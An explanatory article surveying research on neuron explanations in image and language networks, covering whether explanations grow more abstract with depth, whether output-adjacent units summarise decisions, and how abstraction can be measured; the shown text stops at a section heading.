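# Do neuron explanations grow more abstract with depth, and can a final-layer neuron summarise a network's whole decision?

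## What is a neuron explanation, and which neurons are "final-layer" neurons?

A neuron explanation is a short text, usually only a few words such as "legal clauses", that describes what makes one unit of an artificial neural network active or what that unit does to the network's output. Researchers write these texts, or have a language model write them, to try to understand a large network piece by piece. Many researchers expect explanations to move from concrete patterns near the input (an edge in an image, a particular word) to abstract concepts near the output. Some also hope that a unit right beside the output could summarise the network's whole decision. These ideas are separate, because how abstract a unit's explanation is doesn't determine how much the unit affects the decision. For example, a unit that responds to commas can still settle a decision.

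### Neurons, layers and logits

A neuron is one number that a network computes from earlier numbers. For example, a toy spam filter might take three counts from an email as input: exclamation marks, mentions of money, and uses of the recipient's name. Neuron A multiplies these counts by the weights 0.5, 1 and −2, adds the products and subtracts a constant, 0.5. For an email with two exclamation marks, one mention of money and no name, that gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The neuron then applies a simple function called a nonlinearity. Without nonlinearities, the whole network would be equivalent to one weighted sum. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged, so A's output, or activation, is 1.5. If the email had used the name once, the sum would have been −0.5 and the activation 0. Neuron B has the weights 0, −1 and 1 and no constant, so its activation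 is 0 in both cases.

A and B form a layer, which is a group of neurons that take the same earlier numbers as input. The filter ends with two more weighted sums, this time without a nonlinearity. The "spam" score is 2A − B and the "ordinary" score is −A + 2B + 0.5. These raw scores are called logits. The standard way to convert them to probabilities is to raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide each result by the total. For the first email, the logits are 3 and −1, which gives a 98% probability of spam. With the name in the email, the logits are 0 and 0.5, and the probability drops to 38%. In a real network, training sets the weights.

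Neuron A has two good explanations, one based on its input and one on its output. It detects excitable mail about money that does not use the recipient's name, and each unit of its activation adds 2 to the spam score and subtracts 1 from the other score. Most published explanations describe a neuron's input, which matters to anyone who wants to infer a network's decision from a neuron.

### The residual stream

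Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer adds to this list twice, each time using a result computed from the list itself. One update comes from attention, which carries information from one token's position to another. The other comes from an MLP block (a "multilayer perceptron", or feed-forward network), which works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

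Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, define a neuron as one intermediate dimension of the MLP block, meaning one column of the weights with which the block reads the stream, plus the nonlinearity. That covers reading. As for writing, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. If a neuron's vector were (0.2, −0.4) and its activation 1.5, it would add (0.3, −0.6). The final state of the stream at one position is therefore

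$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\Big(\text{attention}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}\,w_{\ell j}\Big)$$

where $x_0$ encodes the token itself, $a_{\ell j}$ is the activation of neuron *j* in layer $\ell$, and $w_{\ell j}$ is its fixed vector. The network rescales this sum and takes one weighted sum of its entries for every token in the vocabulary. Those are the logits for the next token. Whatever layer 3 adds is still a term in the sum at the end, and it reaches the logits directly as well as through whatever later layers compute from it.

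In many recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one (the "gate") through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so some researchers explain a neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles", separately.

### How researchers write and score an explanation

Most later work follows the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 pieces of text, recorded each neuron's activation at each token, and kept the 20 texts on which a given neuron was most active. GPT-4 received those texts with the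 activations marked and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and 0 is no relation.

The scores were mostly low, and they fell towards the later layers. Feldhus and Kopf count only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. The scores were low partly because most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample contains little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a more lenient score, computed on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron.

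What does a high score leave open? Quite a lot, starting with weak activations. Suppose that over five tokens a neuron's true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The prediction misses the weaker response entirely and still scores 0.97. The explanation itself rests on the 20 strongest texts, so it has no particular reason to cover the weaker response either. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), gives an example from a language model: a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. (Cammarata had the original idea for the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.)

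This gap may matter less than it seems. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these blocks' neuron activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons affect the output mostly when they are strongly active.

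The more serious gap is that the explanations describe what text a neuron responds to but not its downstream effects, as OpenAI concedes in its announcement of the method. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or might help keep count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. OpenAI adds that the explanations describe a correlation and could fail on unusual text.

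Bills and colleagues proposed a stricter test called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations in the running network with the simulator's predictions, then compares the resulting change in output probabilities with the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation. Even ablation scoring only checks whether an explanation predicts the activations that matter to the output; the explanation can still omit what the neuron does to the output. Testing that requires steering, which means raising or lowering the neuron's activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation suggests it should. Feldhus and Kopf report that most automated measures are still correlational. They also point out that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns from a vague phrase.

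### Three things called a final-layer neuron

"Final-layer neuron" can mean an output score, a unit in a classifier's last hidden layer, or a neuron in a transformer's last MLP block. "Output-adjacent unit" is a convenient name for any of these, as long as the writer specifies which one.

An output score is a logit, like the "spam" score above. It comes with a label because the network's builders chose which answer each score stands for. It can still need explaining, since the inputs that raise it may not match the label. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an automated agent that generates and edits images and measures how a unit responds. Its developers ran it on an image classifier's output scores to find classes whose scores are higher for some members than for others.

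A unit in a classifier's last hidden layer, like A or B, has no predefined label. In a plain classifier, the logits are weighted sums of only the units in this layer, so what the network extracts from the input can affect the logits only through these units together. Cammarata uses "last layer" to mean this layer in InceptionV1, an early image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely.

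Everything in the spam filter flows through its last hidden layer, but a transformer's residual stream carries information past the last MLP block. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues what happens when one pushes each neuron. The last block therefore holds one thirty-sixth of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons. What the other 35 layers have added is already in the stream, and it reaches the logits whether or not any neuron in the last block reacts to it. "Last" therefore describes only a neuron's place in the order of computation.

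### Is a neuron a fit thing to explain?

All of this assumes that a single neuron has something coherent to explain. For several years most interpretability researchers doubted this, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on things that seem unrelated. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading account of polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. It can fit far more directions than neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. If that is right, the direction is the meaningful unit, and each neuron contributes to many directions. Bills and colleagues had some early evidence for this. In one layer where neurons averaged a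 score of 0.147, they searched for directions that were easy to explain and found ones averaging 0.718, though some improvement was guaranteed because the search optimised that score.

The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few active "features" chosen from a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of the time. Given the stream $x$, feature *i* has the activation

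$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and the SAE rebuilds the stream as a constant plus each feature's activation times that feature's own direction. Training penalises two things, the error of the reconstruction and the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty is what keeps most features at zero. The smallest SAE had about a million features and the largest about 34 million, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the stream.

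Some features were strikingly coherent. One responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the researchers forced its activation to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent error.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether these features simply matched individual neurons. They took a random subset of features from the million-feature SAE and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for about 9% of the variation in the feature, so most of the features had no single neuron that could replace them.

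That result shows that features are not neurons, but it leaves open whether individual neurons are interpretable. The residual stream is a sum, so a feature found in it could be the joint product of a dozen neurons, each with a clear function of its own. The same paper's evidence against neurons comes from a different comparison, in which the researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, then ran an automated explain-and-predict test on 100 of each. The neurons did clearly worse both times, typically firing in several unrelated contexts.

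Cammarata's essay of October 2026 directly disputes that picture. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. The OpenAI project of 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models, but some of it comes from how one counts jobs. During training, one neuron in the essay came to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats that as one job with an offshoot, but a rater who saw only the text fragments could reasonably have called it two unrelated jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job, and calls the essay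 a working hypothesis.

Outside reactions were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Firmer evidence came in November from Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and a judge model given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. Passages about the Titanic, for example, are much easier to tell from random text than from passages about other ships. The team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

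Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellows programme, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. They used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. It adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate this neuron look unrelated, and the automated description of when it fires does not mention John, but its output has one simple function. For a neuron this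 late in the network, the output is surely more informative than the inputs, yet the usual explanation procedure leaves it out.

So the two camps contradict each other less than the titles suggest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that both could be right because concepts overlap in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the MLP neurons, where the interference would create too much noise. That would fit the 82% result, since Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Directions have problems too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks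 when applied at four different strengths, which is hard to reconcile with one direction having one meaning.

It seems reasonable to explain individual neurons, at least where they are strongly active, but to treat the 90% figure as provisional until somebody outside Goodfire has tested it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) promises such a test. So far, it reports how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% of neurons in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a single, clear job, a reader would still have to consider about 286,000 neurons to account for one token in the largest model.

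## Where did the expectation come from, and does it hold in image networks?

The idea that explanations should grow more abstract with depth comes from neuroscience, and researchers tested it on image networks years before anyone used a language model to explain a neuron. In image networks, neurons in deeper layers do respond to more abstract features on average, but there are enough exceptions that depth alone is a poor predictor of what a given neuron responds to.

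### From the visual cortex to image networks

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, called complex cells, also responded to an edge at a certain angle, but across a wider area. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes the wiring they proposed, in which a simple cell receives input from several earlier cells whose small patches of the visual field lie along a line, so an edge along that line activates them all at once.

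*Parallelism in the brain's visual form system* traces to this work a broader belief that the brain analyses what it sees in steps, with simpler cells feeding more complex ones. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* summarises the textbook version, in which the first visual area responds to edges, later areas to shapes and textures, and the inferotemporal cortex to specific objects.

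In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found a similar order in an artificial network. Their network was convolutional, meaning that each neuron takes input from a small window of the previous layer and the network applies the same weights at every position. The resulting grid of activations is called a feature map, and researchers usually treat the whole map as one neuron, or unit. The network had five convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones, and had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

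To find out what a unit responded to, Zeiler and Fergus took one of its strong activations, set the layer's other activations to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards until they reached pixels. This gave a rough picture of the pattern that had caused the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations of randomly chosen units in layers 2 to 5. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs in many poses. Slightly shifting or enlarging a photograph also changed the first layer's activations dramatically but had less effect near the output.

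The photographs that activated one unit in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, and only the reconstruction revealed that the unit was responding to grass in the background. Interpreting the units also depended on two people judging what the pictures showed. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this kind of subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation methods in general.

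### The argument from composition

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this order, which is that each layer in a plain convolutional network can only combine the previous layer's outputs. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a first-layer neuron takes input from 7 × 7 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, about 0.1% of the picture, so no setting of its weights could make it a dog detector. A second-layer neuron combines a window of first-layer outputs and so depends on a larger area, and the area keeps growing with each layer. If every layer used 3 × 3 windows and moved them one step at a time, a neuron in layer *n* would depend on a square of 2*n* + 1 pixels on each side. Real networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes this area grow much faster.

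This argument is good for early layers but weaker for late ones. It sets a limit on how complex a neuron's pattern can be, and that limit rises with depth, but a late neuron need not reach it. For example, a neuron in layer 5 could give one input a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, and so pass on whatever colour or texture that input detected. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) argue that deeper layers should have more capacity to represent visually complex things. Measurements are needed to tell whether they use that capacity.

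The argument also doesn't require a network to combine edges into parts before it recognises objects. A network could recognise a beach directly from a few textures and colours.

### Counting concepts layer by layer

The first large-scale measurement was Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, designed to replace inspection by eye. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions, and highlighted the areas above that level. They then compared the highlighted area with the area of every concept, using a score called intersection over union:

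$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

with both counts added up over all the images. A unit took the label of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. That is a low bar. If a unit highlights 100 pixels and the concept also covers 100, they need to share only eight, since 8/192 is just over 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not how the networks ranked against one another.

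As they expected, colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues published the clearest numbers, from a companion test that used human descriptions of units in a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. Raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and wrote a short phrase describing them. Other raters checked whether the phrase fitted, and the researchers sorted the units that passed this check into types.

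| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units that passed, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

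Colour and texture detectors make up 96% of the units that passed in layer 1 and 18% in layer 5, while object detectors rise from 4% to 59%. So explanations do grow more abstract with depth, on average. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of three other architectures.

The steps in between fit a steady progression less well. Layer 2 has 22 object units and no part units, and no layer has more than 17 part units. Some of this may come from the labels, since a patch of plain blue could be labelled "sky", which counts as an object. But if the network were assembling parts into objects, we would expect far more part units, and we would expect them to appear before the object units. Layer 5 also has 35 units for colour or texture.

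Another problem is that the automatic labels suit late layers better. Among units that people could describe, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5. The concept set contains 584 kinds of object but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that these textures and colours describe only a minority of first-layer units. Part of the apparent rise in clear concepts therefore occurs because the concept set covers late layers better.

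Depth is also not enough to make units abstract. Bau and colleagues compared copies of AlexNet that had learned different tasks, including "self-supervised" ones, in which the correct answers come from the images themselves, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or reassembling a shuffled one. The fifth layers of these self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The network that had learned to add colour had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input images were all grey. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. On that view, AlexNet has object units in layer 5 because recognising scenes requires recognising objects, and five layers are enough to do it.

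### What a whole layer still contains

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) looked at whole layers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and found that objects do not replace colours as an image passes through the network, although counting units can give that impression. They used a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To study a concept such as stripes, they collected images that show it and a set of random images, and trained a linear classifier (another weighted sum) to tell the two sets apart using only the activations in a given layer. The classifier's accuracy on new images indicates how easy the concept is to read at that depth.

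Accuracy rose in the higher layers for objects and other complex concepts, but was high throughout the network for colours. Kim and colleagues used GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and Inception V3, so their results are not directly comparable with the AlexNet counts. The two findings are compatible, though, because a layer can represent colour as a pattern across many units even when few single units specialise in it. A list of explanations for the neurons in a late layer can therefore leave out information that the layer still holds.

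Information can also be present without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Kim and colleagues used the direction that separates a concept's images from the random ones, $v_C$, and calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise the logit $h_k$ of a class *k*. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it would:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } \nabla h_k \cdot v_C > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

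Stripes influenced the "zebra" output in earlier layers. The networks also associated "ping-pong ball" with people of a particular race, and that signal grew stronger closer to the output. Both results fit the expected order. But each concept's score counts only the direction of its effect, so a concept that barely matters can still score 1 if its effect is always in the same direction.

### Are deeper neurons easier to explain?

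If late neurons respond to objects, short explanations should suit them better, since ordinary language has more names for objects than for arrangements of edges. To test this, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used an image generator to produce 50 images from a neuron's explanation, then compared the neuron's response to these with its response to ordinary photographs. One of their scores, the AUC, is the chance that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 means the explanation is no better than a guess. They checked the AUC on output scores, where the right explanation is the class name. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, the true names averaged 0.98 and random names 0.47.

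They then used four automatic methods to explain 50 random neurons at each of five depths in ResNet18. Scores generally rose with depth for all four. The rise was less clear in the AUC than in their other score, which measures how much more strongly the neuron responds on average. Two of the methods, MILAN and FALCON, did little better than chance.

This rise in scores doesn't show a rise in abstraction. The deepest point on the curve is the output layer, whose units come with class names, so good scores there are almost guaranteed. For the other layers, Kopf and colleagues suggest that low-level patterns may be hard to put into words. The image generator also handles vague descriptions such as "white areas" badly. Kopf and colleagues call those descriptions "highly abstract", although a white area is a very concrete visual pattern. The trend also doesn't hold in the language model GPT-2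 XL, where Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores fell towards the later layers.

Testing people with images alone can show whether words are the problem. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) reports three online experiments with 481 participants. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People could sometimes succeed just by noticing that one group was all monkeys and the other wasn't, so in the later experiments the team chose contrast images from the same or similar categories.

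The study used 80 neurons from each network, taken from many depths. People were right 76.2% of the time for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16, an older classifier. The correlation between a neuron's depth and people's accuracy was 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.24 in VGG16, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So people did not find deeper neurons harder to interpret, and the evidence that they found them easier is weak at most.

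Together with CoSy, this suggests that much of the improvement with depth comes from words fitting later neurons better. People can often recognise an early neuron's pattern when they see it, even if no short phrase would describe it precisely. The comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ, but the results are what we would expect if Kopf and colleagues' explanation is right.

Colin and colleagues did find a trend for directions rather than neurons. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used a method similar in purpose to a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activity on those images into ten directions. They tested the direction that was most often the strongest. People did better with these directions than with neurons (85.1% and 81.5%), and accuracy rose with depth, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. Depth still left more than 85% of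 the variation in accuracy between directions unexplained. The gap between directions and neurons widened in deeper layers, which could mean that late layers contain clear concepts that single neurons mix together.

Single neurons may be worse units of explanation than carefully chosen directions, but they still seem far better than arbitrary ones. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them, which preserves all the information, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

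### What late neurons respond to

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked more closely at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 that classifies scenes. They extended Network Dissection by allowing explanations to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single concepts, adds one more at each step, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average overlap score from 0.059 to 0.099.

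Longer explanations sometimes changed what a unit appeared to detect. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", but the longer formula also included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields. The unit evidently detects most kinds of sports ground, a more general concept than "bullring". Counts based on single labels can therefore understate how abstract late units are.

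They can overstate it too. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the layer's 512 neurons by hand and sorted them as follows:

| What the neuron responds to | Neurons | Share of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| A visual pattern whose concepts are related in meaning, such as kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| A visual pattern whose concepts are not obviously related in meaning | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of one concept, such as water that is not blue | 10 | 8% |
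| At least some unrelated things | 40 | 31% |

The neurons in the second row are the most interesting for the question of depth. One is explained as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Although the three names seem unrelated, the images all have vertical rails, for which the concept set had no label. This neuron is coherent, but it detects a fairly simple shape, even though it is in the network's last convolutional layer. Only about two in five of the neurons had both a clear visual pattern and a set of related names for it, whereas the simple version of the hierarchy would predict roughly that for all of them.

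The same method produced a starker result in a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Mu and Andreas examined its last hidden layer, whose neurons are output-adjacent in the strict sense. Many followed crude rules about words, which shows that a neuron one step from the answer can be concrete and, for that reason, easy to explain. One responds when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second, and pushes the network towards answering "contradiction". The search could not have found more abstract concepts, because the list available to it covered only words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences. Even so, the better these rules described a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

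### Do class scores depend on whole objects?

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet base their class scores largely on texture. On the simple view, these scores should rest on the most abstract evidence in the network, because they come last and have names like "cat". The researchers used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock, and found that people tended to classify the images by shape, while networks tended to use texture. In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge reported that models using only small local features could approximate ordinary networks surprisingly well. If ordinary networks work this way, a high "cat" score might reflect patches of fur, with no unit that represents a whole cat.

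Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the borrowed "texture" often included pieces of outline. It also covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from across the image. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

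In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the altered images into 16 categories. The figures below are percentages of the accuracy on the original images.

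| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet50 depends most on local shape and much less on texture. This counters the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that such networks rely mainly on texture, but it gives little support to the idea that the final score sums up a whole object. The network keeps 83% of its accuracy when the picture is cut into nine shuffled pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, and loses most of it only when the pieces shrink to about 37 pixels. It seems to need recognisable fragments more than a complete outline. People also cope well with nine shuffled pieces, so this test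 can't show that they have a whole-object representation that the network lacks.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose images that a ResNet50 had already classified with high confidence, and because shuffling creates artificial edges between tiles, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The differences between the networks are more informative. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture and depth, yet better training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after local shape was removed. Subject matter also had an effect. ResNet50 relied much more on texture when the team trained it on satellite images, and it relied heavily on colour when they trained it on most of the medical collections they tried.

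## How can the abstraction of an explanation be measured?

The image studies sorted units into colours, textures, parts and objects, and treated that order as a scale from concrete to abstract. Text has no ready-made scale like this. For example, it isn't obvious whether "France" is a more abstract explanation than "commas between items in a list". The answer depends on what "abstract" means, and researchers use the word for at least four properties that need different measures.

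### Four meanings of "abstract"

Linguists and psychologists mostly use two of these meanings, which *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* (Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli, 2022) illustrates. "Animal" is more abstract than "fish" because it is more general, while "glory" is more abstract than "banana" because nobody can see, touch or taste glory.

Work on neural networks adds two properties of a unit's behaviour, rather than of the wording of its explanation. A unit is independent of surface form if it responds to a meaning however the text expresses it. It depends on wide context if many parts of the text affect its activation.

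| Property | Less abstract | More abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | dogs | animals |
| Lack of a perceivable referent | stripes | justice |
| Independence from surface form | the word "wait" | a change of plan, in any words |
| Dependence on wide context | the name "Robert" | a hesitant tone across a paragraph |

One unit can be abstract by some of these standards and concrete by others. A unit that fires only on the word "justice" has a subject nobody can point to, but it still depends on the surface form of the text. A unit that responds to dogs under any description, including breed names and barking, has a concrete subject but does not depend on particular words. "White areas", which Kopf and colleagues called highly abstract, is abstract only in that it is general.

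The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguishes six senses of abstraction. *Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Gain and Siegelmann, 2019) treats abstraction as compression and gives one score to a whole network, so the score doesn't help to compare neurons.

### Scoring the words of an explanation

The most direct way to measure an explanation's abstraction is to score its words. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2013) reports ratings from more than 4,000 people, on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions explained that you can teach someone "couch" by pointing at one, but need other words to explain "justice". The ratings cover 39,954 words and two-word expressions, with averages such as 5.0 for "banana" and 1.45 for "glory".

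Although the instructions mentioned all five senses, people relied mainly on sight and touch. The word "deafening" had an average rating of only 1.41, so a neuron that responds to descriptions of loud noise would look as abstract as one that responds to glory.

For generality, researchers often use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of increasingly specific categories. The simplest of three measures that Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, tried is

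$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1+d}{20}$$

where *d* is the number of broader categories above the noun and 20 is the maximum depth of the tree. "Dog" has 14 categories above it, from "canine" up to "entity", which gives 0.75. "Food" has only four and scores 0.25. A low score therefore means a general word.

Concreteness and specificity are only weakly related. Bolognesi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.36 between them across 13,518 nouns, so either one accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in the other. They also correspond to different patterns in ordinary text. Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli found that general words are more frequent than specific ones, while words without a perceivable referent appear in more varied contexts than words with one.

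Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024), in *Specificity ratings for English data*, had people judge specificity directly, by picking the most and least specific of four words. They rescaled all their scores to run from 0 to 1. Here is how three possible neuron explanations would score:

| Explanation | Concreteness | Specificity, as people rate it |
|---|---|---|
| "maggots" | 0.992 | 1 |
| "the body" | 0.994 | 0.195 |
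| "knowledge" | 0.128 | 0 |

"Maggots" is concrete by both standards and "knowledge" is abstract by both, while "the body" names something perceivable but is a general term. Specific words with no perceivable referent are rarer. One example is "neurotic", which has a concreteness of 0.163 and a specificity of 0.8.

On the same rescaled range, the WordNet formula gives 0.688 for "dog", 0.125 for "body" and 0.062 for "food", which roughly matches people's judgements. It is far off for "radiator", which gets 0.125 from WordNet and 0.959 from people, probably because the formula uses only the first sense that WordNet lists for each word.

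Another difficulty is that neuron explanations are usually phrases. Averaging the scores of their main words would give "the word 'justice'" and "appeals to justice" nearly the same score, although they describe very different units.

### Does the unit respond to a meaning or to particular words?

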